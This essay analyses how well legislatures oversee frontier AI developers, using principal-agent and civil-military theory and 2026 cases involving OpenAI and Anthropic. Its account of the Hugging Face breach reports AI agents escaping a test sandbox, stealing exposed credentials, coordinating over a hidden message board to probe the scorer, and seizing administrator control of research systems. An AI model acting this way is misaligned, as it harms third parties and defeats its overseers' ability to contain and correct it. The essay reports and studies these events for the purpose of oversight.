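# How effective is legislative oversight of frontier AI developers?

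## What legislative oversight is and how its effect can be judged

Legislative oversight is the work a legislature does to monitor and influence the people and organisations that carry out its laws or have to obey them. In the United States, members of Congress do most of this work in committees, where they hold hearings, demand documents, question witnesses and publish what they find. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), the framers of the US Constitution expected Congress to follow the example of the British House of Commons, whose members already investigated ministers. Oversight therefore developed as a check on the executive, and most scholarship on it still concerns government departments. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), are a newer and rather different target.

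The term "legislative oversight" is often used for three different activities. A legislature makes law, for example by requiring developers to report serious accidents. It investigates, for example by asking a company what happened in a particular accident. It also supervises the agencies that apply the law, for example by asking a regulator why it did not act on the reports it received. An investigation may reveal the need for a law, and a law may create an agency that needs supervision. But the three activities require different powers. A senator can question a chief executive by letter without creating any rule, and a parliament that passes an AI act still has to find out whether anyone obeys it.

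Scholars disagree about what counts as oversight. *Congressional Oversight* (Oleszek, 2010), an overview for members of Congress, collects three definitions. Joseph Harris, in 1964, limited the term to review after the fact. Joel Aberbach, in 1990, included review while a programme is still running. Morris Ogul, in 1976, counted any behaviour by legislators or their staff that has an impact on the bureaucracy, intended or not. Ogul's definition makes it hard to judge whether oversight works, because behaviour that had no impact would not count as oversight. It is safer to define oversight by what legislators do and then look separately for its effect.

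### Why a company is harder to oversee than an agency

Political scientists usually describe oversight as a relationship between a principal, who sets a task or rule, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent may want something different and knows more about how the work is going, a gap called information asymmetry. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argued that as long as legislators can still reward and punish an agency, delegating authority to it amounts to giving that authority up only when the agency knows so much more than they do that they cannot tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones. Legislators in that position would not know when to impose a penalty.

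Their model puts every possible policy on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator's ideal policy is 0.3 and the policy in force is 0.5. She would accept any proposal between 0.1 and 0.5, because it is closer to her ideal than the present policy is, and reject anything outside that range. But she cannot see where a proposal falls on the line. She can spend resources to find out, or she can listen to an informant who already knows. If the informant's own ideal is 0.9, he has a motive to describe a proposal at 0.8 as though it were at 0.3. What she can learn from him therefore depends on his motives, which she can partly change, for instance by penalizing lies.

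The theoretical model assumes that the legislator has a proposal to accept or reject, but a developer that trains or releases an AI model does not submit one to her. Unless an existing law covers the matter, she can object and try to get a law passed, but the developer releases the AI model in the meantime. Strictly speaking, a company is not the legislature's agent until a law gives it duties.

Congress also lacks most of its usual oversight tools when it deals with AI developers. It sets a federal agency's budget and jurisdiction, the Senate confirms or rejects the agency's head, inspectors general examine the agency from within, and Congress can impeach and remove its officials as a last resort. Oleszek lists most of these among the standard techniques of oversight, but almost none of them apply to a private firm. A developer gets its money from investors and customers, its board chooses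 the chief executive, and the company decides what to build. Legislators are left with hearings, investigations, any reporting duties they manage to enact, and the threat of further law.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Because legislators have so few tools, their oversight depends heavily on what they can find out. Lupia and McCubbins identify three ways to get information. Legislators can monitor the work directly, which takes time and defeats part of the purpose of delegating it. They can rely on the agent's own account, though the agent may prefer to withhold useful information. Or they can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who has separate interests and may slant the information to serve them.

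*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides oversight into two types by how it starts. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect routinely, without waiting for a complaint. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its typical tools as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor conduct. Legislators then step in when someone complains. Patrols are expensive, and legislators may spend months examining conduct that nobody objects to. McCubbins and Schwartz thought a Congress that seemed to neglect oversight might be making a sensible choice to rely on alarms.

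A committee would be patrolling if it required every frontier developer to submit a log of its models' misbehaviour each quarter, whether or not anyone had complained. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, does something a little like this. It documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report and has urged companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR is not a legislature, and companies can ignore its advice. A real example of a fire alarm is the inquiry that Senator Josh Hawley opened in September 2026 after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers.

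That other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI described what happened in a technical report the following month. From 8 July, AI agents (copies of the models working through tasks with software tools) reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff found the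 likely link on 20 July, and the company disclosed it publicly on 21 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. An OpenAI team had already noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

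The public account of these events rests on two of the three sources that Lupia and McCubbins describe, the company's own report and a third party that the company invited in. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, though they state that, except where they flagged it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded the incidents in training, which go back to May, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source on how its staff handled the May warnings. The investigators stand by their findings but admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but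 legislators have to allow for such a motive. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports Hawley's complaint that the outside reviewers had "limited visibility" into what came before and after the attack, and the published terms of the review show that he was right.

### Information, interest and influence

An alarm can ring without anyone doing much about it. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023), in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, who compared fifteen democracies, name three attributes that together produce oversight:

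- **Information:** legislators have access to the facts, which in practice also means having staff who can make sense of them.
- **Interest:** they are willing to do the work, even when it embarrasses their own party or brings them no votes.
- **Influence:** they can use what they learn in ways that those they oversee will take seriously.

Strength in one of these does not make up for the absence of another. A committee that has complete test records but cannot impose consequences based on them can do little more than embarrass a developer. The power to levy enormous fines is also of little use if the committee doesn't know about the models a company keeps for internal use, because it will not know when to levy them. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so nobody outside the company could have learned of it by studying OpenAI's products.

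The framework comes from the study of armies, which are publicly funded and take orders. When a legislature oversees a company instead, influence is therefore the requirement it is most likely to lack. It can lack interest or information in either case.

### Activity, output and changed conduct

The easiest way to judge oversight is to count hearings, letters and witnesses, but these counts can overstate or understate how much oversight took place. MacDonald (2023) read the opening statements of committee and subcommittee chairs at one congressional committee's non-legislative hearings, and found that a substantial share of the hearings contained no oversight of the bureaucracy. Over roughly three decades, the hearings had shifted from scrutinizing agencies' decisions to discussing problems more generally. Counts of AI hearings have the same problem, because a hearing spent speculating about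 the future of work counts as much as one spent examining why a company resumed a particular test.

Counts also leave out much of the oversight that takes place. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concluded from new data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Oleszek expected this, because legislators do some of their overseeing in informal meetings, correspondence and casework for constituents, without calling it oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also point out that committee chairs can use oversight to make themselves look good to interest groups and voters. Questioning a famous chief executive on television may serve that purpose even if the company changes nothing.

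Output (reports, bills and laws) is a better measure, because producing it at least requires someone to reach a conclusion. But a report may be ignored, and a law may require only what companies were already doing. The factors that Oleszek says help oversight succeed include a committed chair, cooperation between the parties, experienced investigators, and follow-through, which means making sure that someone acts on the committee's recommendations.

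The ultimate test of oversight is whether it changes what developers do, such as whether a developer holds a model back, contains its tests more tightly, or discloses an accident sooner than it otherwise would have. This is much harder to establish, and researchers have not settled it even for government agencies, for which they have decades of records. *Congress in the Administrative State*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, argues that oversight significantly affects what agencies do. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes as unresolved the wider dispute over whether legislatures control bureaucracies at all.

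The effect of oversight is hard to judge partly because it depends on what the company would have done if no legislator had taken an interest. After the breach, by its own account, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and published a plan for stronger containment and monitoring in August. These main steps came before Hawley's letter in September, though someone looking only at the situation in October might credit his inquiry with the tighter controls. OpenAI also had good reasons of its own to act, since its agents had gained administrator-level control over part of its research infrastructure on 19 July.

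Even the order of events does not show whether oversight had an effect, because people who expect scrutiny may change their behaviour before it arrives. OpenAI's executives could have guessed in July that Congress would take an interest, and acted partly for that reason. Saideman and colleagues describe this as Congress getting "into the heads" of officers and defence officials before, during and after they act. An overseer that people fear might rarely have to act, so its record would show few hearings and no penalties, much like that of an overseer everyone ignores.

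To tell the two apart, Saideman and colleagues asked members of the armed forces whether they thought about the legislature when they made decisions, and most answered no, or not much. It would be worth asking people at AI companies the same question, though executives might have reasons to overstate or understate the legislature's influence. Internal messages written before a decision would be better evidence. They may show, for example, that staff delayed a release because they expected to have to explain it to a committee, even if the committee never met.

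## What civil-military relations theory says about controlling an expert organisation

Democracies were trying to control one kind of expert organisation, the military, long before AI developers existed. A general knows more about fighting a war than a minister or a member of parliament does, and he commands armed people, so he could in principle disregard them both. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named this the civil-military problematique. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* relays his argument that a democracy needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, but subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. Feaver was clear that civilians who know less are "still rightfully in charge".

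Feaver (2025) argues in *Right or Wrong?* that civilians have the right to be wrong. An officer who thinks a lawful order is foolish may say so, but then has to carry it out. By the same reasoning, legislators who could not train a language model have authority over the people who can, at least once they have passed a law. Theorists disagree about how civilians can make this authority effective.

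### Leaving experts alone or questioning them

Samuel Huntington began the modern debate with *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which distinguished two ways for civilians to control an army. Under subjective control, a particular civilian group, such as a party or one branch of government, increases its power over the officers and makes them share its outlook. Under objective control, civilians let officers run military affairs by professional standards, and in return the officers stay out of politics and obey. Huntington preferred objective control because a professional officer corps would serve whichever civilians legitimately held power.

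According to Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, Huntington's theory led him to predict that the United States would never build the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless its "societal imperative", roughly the country's dominant ideas and institutions, changed. But the United States prevailed in the Cold War, and Feaver found that by many of Huntington's own indicators civilians had not used objective control to do it, as Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* recounts.

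Objective control of AI developers would look a lot like self-regulation. Legislators would state their aims and leave the companies' engineers to work out how to meet them. But Huntington's case for objective control depends on a politically neutral profession with common standards, a sense of duty to society and some control over who may practise. AI engineers have no licensing body that could strike off a colleague for releasing an unsafe model, and their employers argue publicly for and against laws that would apply to them.

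Eliot Cohen rejected the idea of a separate military sphere. In *Supreme Command* (2002) he studied how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion dealt with their generals, and found that the leaders questioned the generals constantly, often about details, and expected blunt answers. He called this an "unequal dialogue", because both sides spoke frankly but only the civilian had the authority to decide. The civilian had to know enough to recognise a weak answer and ask again, but did not need the general's expertise. All four leaders headed governments and could summon their commanders whenever they liked, whereas a member of a congressional committee may get five minutes with a chief executive and not see them again for a year.

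### Feaver's model of working and shirking

In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) treated civil-military relations as a strategic game between civilians, as principal, and the military, as their agent. Civilians decide how intrusively to monitor. They can rely largely on what the military reports, or they can inspect, question and put their own people close to the work. The military decides whether to work or to shirk. Shirking means doing something other than what civilians would want if they knew everything the military knows, so even an army that fights hard may be shirking. Officers can shirk by inflating the estimated cost of an operation they dislike, by leaking to the press, or by delaying. Civilians may not find out, and may not punish anyone if they do.

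In Feaver's account, civilians monitor officers less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. Officers' obedience is never automatic. It depends partly on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', since officers who want the same thing as the government have nothing to gain by shirking, and partly on the punishment they expect. He thought relations deteriorated after the Cold War because civilians still monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but their preferences and the officers' had diverged, and officers no longer expected much punishment.

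Detection and punishment are separate steps, as the two cases in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) show. In both cases, the president knew what his general was doing. Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War. Colin Powell, the most senior US officer in 1992 and 1993, blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly and kept his post.

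The principal in Feaver's model is the civilian executive. *Called to Testify*, a study of congressional hearings on defence, notes that such models often leave out Congress, although the US military also answers to it. Huntington, in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, had already argued that the Constitution, which the framers designed to secure civilian control, obstructed it in the twentieth century. Officers with two superiors can take a dispute with one to the other. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that securing Iraq after an invasion could take several hundred thousand troops, which contradicted the defence secretary's plans. Congress needed his candid estimate, but an administration might well see the same testimony as shirking.

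### The deterrence condition

A simple rule captures the part of Feaver's model that deals with punishment. It leaves out much of his reasoning, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The agent complies when

p × q × s > g

Here p is the chance that the principal detects shirking, q is the chance that detection leads to a penalty, s is the size of the penalty, and g is what the agent gains by shirking. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

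A hypothetical developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests that a law requires. The authorities have a 50% chance of detecting this. Because investigations stall, lawyers settle and majorities change, only one detection in ten leads to a penalty, which is $1 billion. The table shows this case and three variations on it.

| Case | p | q | s | Expected penalty |
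|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | $1bn | $50m |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.1 | $1bn | $100m |
| Half of detections lead to a penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1bn | $250m |
| Penalty five times as large | 0.5 | 0.1 | $5bn | $250m |

At the starting point, the expected penalty is a quarter of the gain, so the developer releases the model early. Perfect detection would double the expected penalty to $100 million, which is still less than the gain. Transparency alone does not deter the developer here, because the authorities would still act on only a tenth of what they know. There is much more room to improve q, which could rise tenfold, than p, which starts at 0.5 and can at most double.

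Information is also more valuable when penalties reliably follow detection. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 100% adds $50 million to the expected penalty when q is 0.1, and $250 million when q is 0.5.

The rule assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, but a firm short of cash might gamble when a profitable one might not. The company also acts on its own guesses about p and q, which may be badly wrong. Publicity can also penalise the company without any vote in Congress, if customers or investors leave when they learn of misconduct. Transparency then raises q as well as p. The hypothetical case assumes this does not happen, which may be unrealistic for a company that sells on a reputation for safety.

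### Fifteen legislatures compared

Saideman and colleagues used interviews to assess legislators' information, interest and influence in fifteen democracies across the Americas, East Asia, Oceania and Europe. Only the German Bundestag matched the US Congress on all three.

The other legislatures often lacked basic means of oversight that these two had. At least six US congressional committees do some oversight of national defence, and their members have security clearances and sizable expert staffs. Many members of defence committees elsewhere cannot see classified information at all. Members of the Chilean Congress told the researchers that they were still trying to learn how much the military was spending and had not yet tried to influence it.

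The differences in oversight depended more on the number and focus of the committees responsible for defence, and on how much control the government had over them, than on whether the system was presidential or parliamentary. The researchers had expected the type of system to matter more, but both types contained strong and weak cases. A committee that covers both foreign affairs and defence often treats defence as secondary, but the combined committees of the French and Australian Senates do more oversight than the Canadian House of Commons' dedicated committee on national defence.

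The government's control of the legislature helps to explain Canada's result. Party discipline there and in New Zealand usually stifles oversight, whereas British backbenchers are more independent and Australian governments lack a majority in the upper house. In Brazil and Chile the executive dominates the legislature, so the expected rivalry between them produces little scrutiny. Coalition governments in Belgium, Finland and Norway fall in between. A coalition party that does not run the defence ministry wants to know about developing scandals, but a scandal would hurt it too.

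Outside bodies can either replace a legislature's work or strengthen it. Swedish legislators can leave much of this work to a defence commission outside parliament. In Germany, the Bundestag's defence committee selects a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who reports directly to the committee. Saideman and colleagues recommend connecting such bodies to committees, and the advice would also apply to independent evaluators of AI models. If an evaluator reports only to ministers, legislators may assume that someone else is handling oversight.

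These findings rest on interviews and the researchers' judgement. The two explanations emerged from the same fifteen countries that had contradicted the original hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested them on new cases. According to Carleton University, the 2023 article treats Germany and Japan as "hard cases" because they fit the explanations poorly. *Overseen or Overlooked?* (Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman, 2025) develops the argument at book length and concludes that most legislatures lack the capability or the motivation for robust oversight.

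Congress ranks high partly because of its power over defence budgets and promotions, so its ranking does not carry over to AI companies. The two explanations carry over better, because any legislature has to decide which committee is responsible for AI and whether the government can silence that committee.

### Whom Congress asks

Even the strongest legislature gets much of its information from the organisation it oversees. *Called to Testify* covers more than 6,500 witness appearances before the House Armed Services Committee in eleven Congresses, those of 1975–76, 1985–86 and 1995–96 and all eight from 2001 to 2016. For each appearance, the researchers recorded whether the witness was a government civilian, a member of the military or someone from outside the federal government.

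Witnesses from outside the federal government averaged a quarter of the total, ranging from 18 to 36 percent. The military share peaked at 55 percent in 1975–76 and otherwise ranged from 31 to 47 percent, with higher figures early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The researchers chose the House committee because they thought any effects of polarization and divided government would most likely appear there, but they found the mix of witnesses fairly stable. Outsiders were slightly more common when the president's opponents controlled the House, though the researchers call that evidence only suggestive.

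The share of civilian government witnesses who came from the legislative branch rose from 3 percent in 2007–08 to 23 percent in 2013–14. These witnesses included analysts from Congress's own research bodies and some members and staff. The change bears on legislative expertise because a committee can question the Pentagon better when it has also heard from people who do not work there.

The number of witnesses does not indicate what they said or whether anything changed afterwards, and some testimony has had large effects. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson told a Senate committee that China's threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years, and defence planners then organized years of debate around the "Davidson window". The CIA's director later described 2027 as the date by which China's military was to be capable of invading, which is different from a date for an invasion. Expert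 witnesses can shape how legislators think about a subject as well as inform them.

Military commanders testify every year, so these hearings are a form of police-patrol oversight. The heads of AI companies have no comparable annual hearing before Congress. If they did, the defence figures suggest that a committee should also hear from outsiders.

### The price of control

Unlike armies, AI developers do not belong to the state, yet governments increasingly depend on them for military technology. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, apply a theory of indirect governance to this situation. A competent company can do things that officials can't, which makes it both useful to the state and hard for officials to control. Strict control reduces the company's competence or the state's access to it, so the state cannot maximise both competence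 and control.

The paper examines how states prevent poor effort and the development or use of technology in ways they do not want. It calls the first problem "shirking" and the second "slippage", while Feaver uses "shirking" for both. States can use rules or their own capabilities, and can do so hierarchically or cooperatively, which gives four modes of control.

| | Rules | State capabilities |
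|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | Hard regulation: binding duties, monitoring and sanctions | Centralised capacity-building: the state develops its own expertise and can manage without the company |
| **Cooperative** | Soft regulation: voluntary guidelines without enforcement | Collaborative capacity-building: the state and the company pool their resources |

Rapid technological change pushes states towards soft regulation, because officials cannot keep up and do not want to slow the companies down. Strong geopolitical competition makes states want control and favours building their own capabilities. Johansen and Kruck expect hard regulation when both pressures are strong and collaboration when both are moderate. They find that the United States has moved through all four modes in its dealings with developers of autonomous weapons, starting with collaboration and ending with hard regulation.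 In 1999, Michael Desch made a related argument about armies. *Agency Theory* summarises it as the claim that civilian control is weakest when the external threat is lowest.

This scheme does not require elected legislators to take part. Johansen and Kruck count duties in contracts as hard regulation alongside duties in law, so officials can tightly control a company without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic in 2026.

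### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?*, published by the Hudson Institute, that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such weapons. The immediate dispute was therefore over who could decide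 on future uses.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) had reported an official's concession that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government applications. But the Pentagon had alternatives. One company, identified as xAI by a source in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026), had already accepted "all lawful use". By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems.

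The deterrence condition helps explain why the threat failed to change Anthropic's position. The company announced its refusal, so nobody had to detect it, and Hegseth had made it clear that he would act. Both p and q were therefore close to 1. But the contract was small next to the company's income. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports a revenue run rate (current revenue projected over a year) of $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May, so the full $200 million was about 1.4 percent of the February figure. The designation threatened to cost Anthropic more than the contract, since it could also drive away other defence contractors, but the public reaction helped the company. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

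Another federal action affected more of Anthropic's business. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling both for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed, according to Fried, to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before release. This fits the condition because the penalty was much larger. It is weak evidence, though, since Anthropic may have objected less to these demands than to giving up its restrictions on weapons and surveillance.

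Fried sympathetically sets out the Pentagon's case that terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" require political and legal judgement, and that a supplier that can suspend its service according to its own reading of them has something like a veto over military operations. Anthropic argues that developers remain responsible for how customers use their systems. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired officer Scott Rutter accuses Anthropic of inconsistency but also criticizes "regulation by contract", in which procurement officers and companies negotiate the rules for AI in war. Neither side's argument justifies letting the Pentagon and Anthropic settle the matter without the legislature.

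### What part Congress played

Several senators made the same complaint before the deadline. Thom Tillis, a Republican, said Congress needed to weigh in if the technology could lead to mass surveillance, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, blamed Congress for setting no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected a settlement and noted that there were other suppliers. On the day of the deadline, he and three other senior senators from both parties sent a private letter urging the two sides to resolve the dispute, according to Briefly's *Scoop*. Trump and Hegseth acted against the company the same day.

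A letter to the defence, intelligence and appropriations committees had asked for stronger measures, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Its signatories wanted the committees to summon Hegseth, request documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and require regular reports on AI in classified systems. In October the Congressional Research Service still wrote that Congress "may" conduct oversight of the designation.

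Earlier legislation mattered more than anything members of Congress did during the dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to different results in court. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In August a federal court in California ruled against the Pentagon under that law and found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington held by two votes to one that this wording did not require hostile intent, and upheld the designation. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the act's mandatory procedures as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic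 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

Congress influenced this dispute through the wording of legislation it had passed years earlier. This was not oversight, because members did not use the legislation to learn about or guide what either side was doing. The judges also tolerated the skipped procedures, which shows how safeguards can lose force after a legislature enacts them.

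Existing law gives Congress some information about military AI. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, and must report annually until 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither duty covers the terms on which a developer supplies a general-purpose model. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. It suggested that members could write the directive into law, require further notifications or restrict funds for particular uses.

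The annual defence bill was the obvious place to do this. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, but a vote to open the way to debate failed in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Legislators were negotiating the final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Nine months after the ultimatum, Congress had still not settled the question Slotkin said it had left open.

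### How far a company resembles an army

AI developers differ from armies most in what makes people obey. A US officer swears an oath to the Constitution and can face a court-martial for disobeying a lawful order. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, has written that senior officers also promise Congress before confirmation that they will give it their candid professional opinion. An AI company's chief executive has made no such promise and owes duties to the company and its shareholders. An army also has only one employer, whereas Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and keep growing.

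These differences mean that Huntington's theory, which relies on professional loyalty, can't simply be applied to AI companies. Feaver now places more weight on norms than he once did, and thinks future scholars should concentrate on strengthening them. *Principled Agents* (2017) also amends agency theory to account for the culture of each military service. Culture matters in AI companies too, since Anthropic refused terms that a rival accepted. But a company's culture may not include the idea that elected officials have a right to be wrong.

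The analogy is stronger where it concerns information and punishment. Legislators face the same information asymmetry with a developer as with a general, and the deterrence condition does not depend on an oath. Principal-agent theory came from economics, where it described employers and workers or shareholders and managers, and Feaver had to adapt it to soldiers. It may suit companies better than armies, because it leaves out loyalty, and companies have less of it. A law with duties and penalties can then serve some of the purposes that oaths and military discipline serve in an army.

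Unlike serving officers, who cannot simply move to a competing army, an AI developer's staff can leave for a competitor. This freedom can help legislators, because an engineer who resigns may be willing to describe what she saw, and a developer that fears losing its best people has a reason to take their objections seriously. It can also weaken control, because an engineer who dislikes one country's rules may take her knowledge to a company in another.

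Competition between developers makes control easier for a customer and harder for a legislature. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms, but a legislature that wants safer models cannot get them by changing suppliers. Competition also means that a developer that delays a release to finish its tests may lose customers to one that does not. In the deterrence condition, avoiding that loss is part of g, the gain from ignoring the rule. A law that applies to every developer in the market reduces g for all of them, because each can expect its rivals to wait too. An inquiry into a single company leaves that part of g unchanged.

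## How congressional committees get testimony and documents from companies

Congress has no standing right to inspect an AI developer's files. A committee that wants testimony or documents usually asks for them first and uses its legal powers only if the company refuses. The usual steps are a letter, a voluntary briefing, a transcribed interview, a subpoena, a contempt vote and a court case. Committees often skip steps, and few inquiries reach court.

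### Letters and briefings

Any member of Congress can write to a company to request information. The company may answer fully, in part or not at all, and no law penalizes it for not answering. Members set their own deadlines, and the letters they sent OpenAI in August and September 2026 gave it between two and just over three weeks. A company's main reason to answer is what the member might do next. A committee chair can call a hearing and start the process for a subpoena, a legally binding demand for testimony or documents, but a member of the minority party can usually do neither.

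Minority members of Congress cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. House Democrats therefore needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to act after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Casar, Ramirez and seventeen colleagues (2026) wrote to him on 10 August, asking him to schedule hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. He was free to ignore the letter, as the companies would have been if it had been sent to them. His spokesman did not respond to requests for comment, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

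The minority has some ways around this. House rules let it call its own witnesses once the majority has convened a hearing, and any committee member can propose a subpoena. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Democrat, proposed one for the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Her subcommittee approved it 8 to 2 because three Republicans voted with her, and the department received the subpoena. Lee also signed the letter about AI, but she would again need Republican votes to subpoena anyone.

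Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the request to Johnson, also wrote to the two companies. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatories and 23 numbered questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The members asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and how the company had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. They also asked whether any model had left notes to help later models escape OpenAI's controls. They requested answers by 24 August and asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the incident.

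OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) complained in response that the company had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by others, and had not released the logs. The questions he listed as unanswered included how many times models had gained unauthorized internet access, what had happened to the credentials they took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. In a footnote to its reply, the company mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not describe or count them.

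By Casar's account, Anthropic did no better than OpenAI. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. One of them was how many times in the past year a model running inside the company had acted outside its authorized container. Casar gave both companies until 15 September, but he could take no further step alone if they missed that date too.

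Casar is a party to this dispute, though his office linked to both companies' replies so that readers could judge them. He also asked for more than a committee normally needs. Logs of a cyberattack may contain working attack methods, so a company has better reasons to refuse to publish them than to refuse to show them to investigators privately. But the exchange did lead both companies to answer in writing, and it produced a list of open questions that a chair with subpoena power could use.

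A voluntary briefing is a private meeting in which company staff explain something to members or their aides. Any member can ask for one, and it can happen within days if the company is willing. The company decides whom to send and what to show. Briefings suit companies because there is usually no transcript, so a company can appear cooperative without creating a record that anyone could check later. On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI had more reason to take this request seriously than Casar's because Ogles was a chairman.

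### Interviews and subpoenas

In a transcribed interview, committee lawyers question an employee for several hours, usually in private, while a stenographer records the answers. The witness attends voluntarily, normally with a lawyer, and may decline to answer a particular question. Arranging an interview often takes weeks because the two sides negotiate the date and the topics. Interviews suit technical subjects better than public hearings do, because an engineer can spend an hour explaining who received a monitoring alert and why nobody stopped the test. A deposition is similar, but the witness testifies under oath and the committee can compel attendance with a subpoena.

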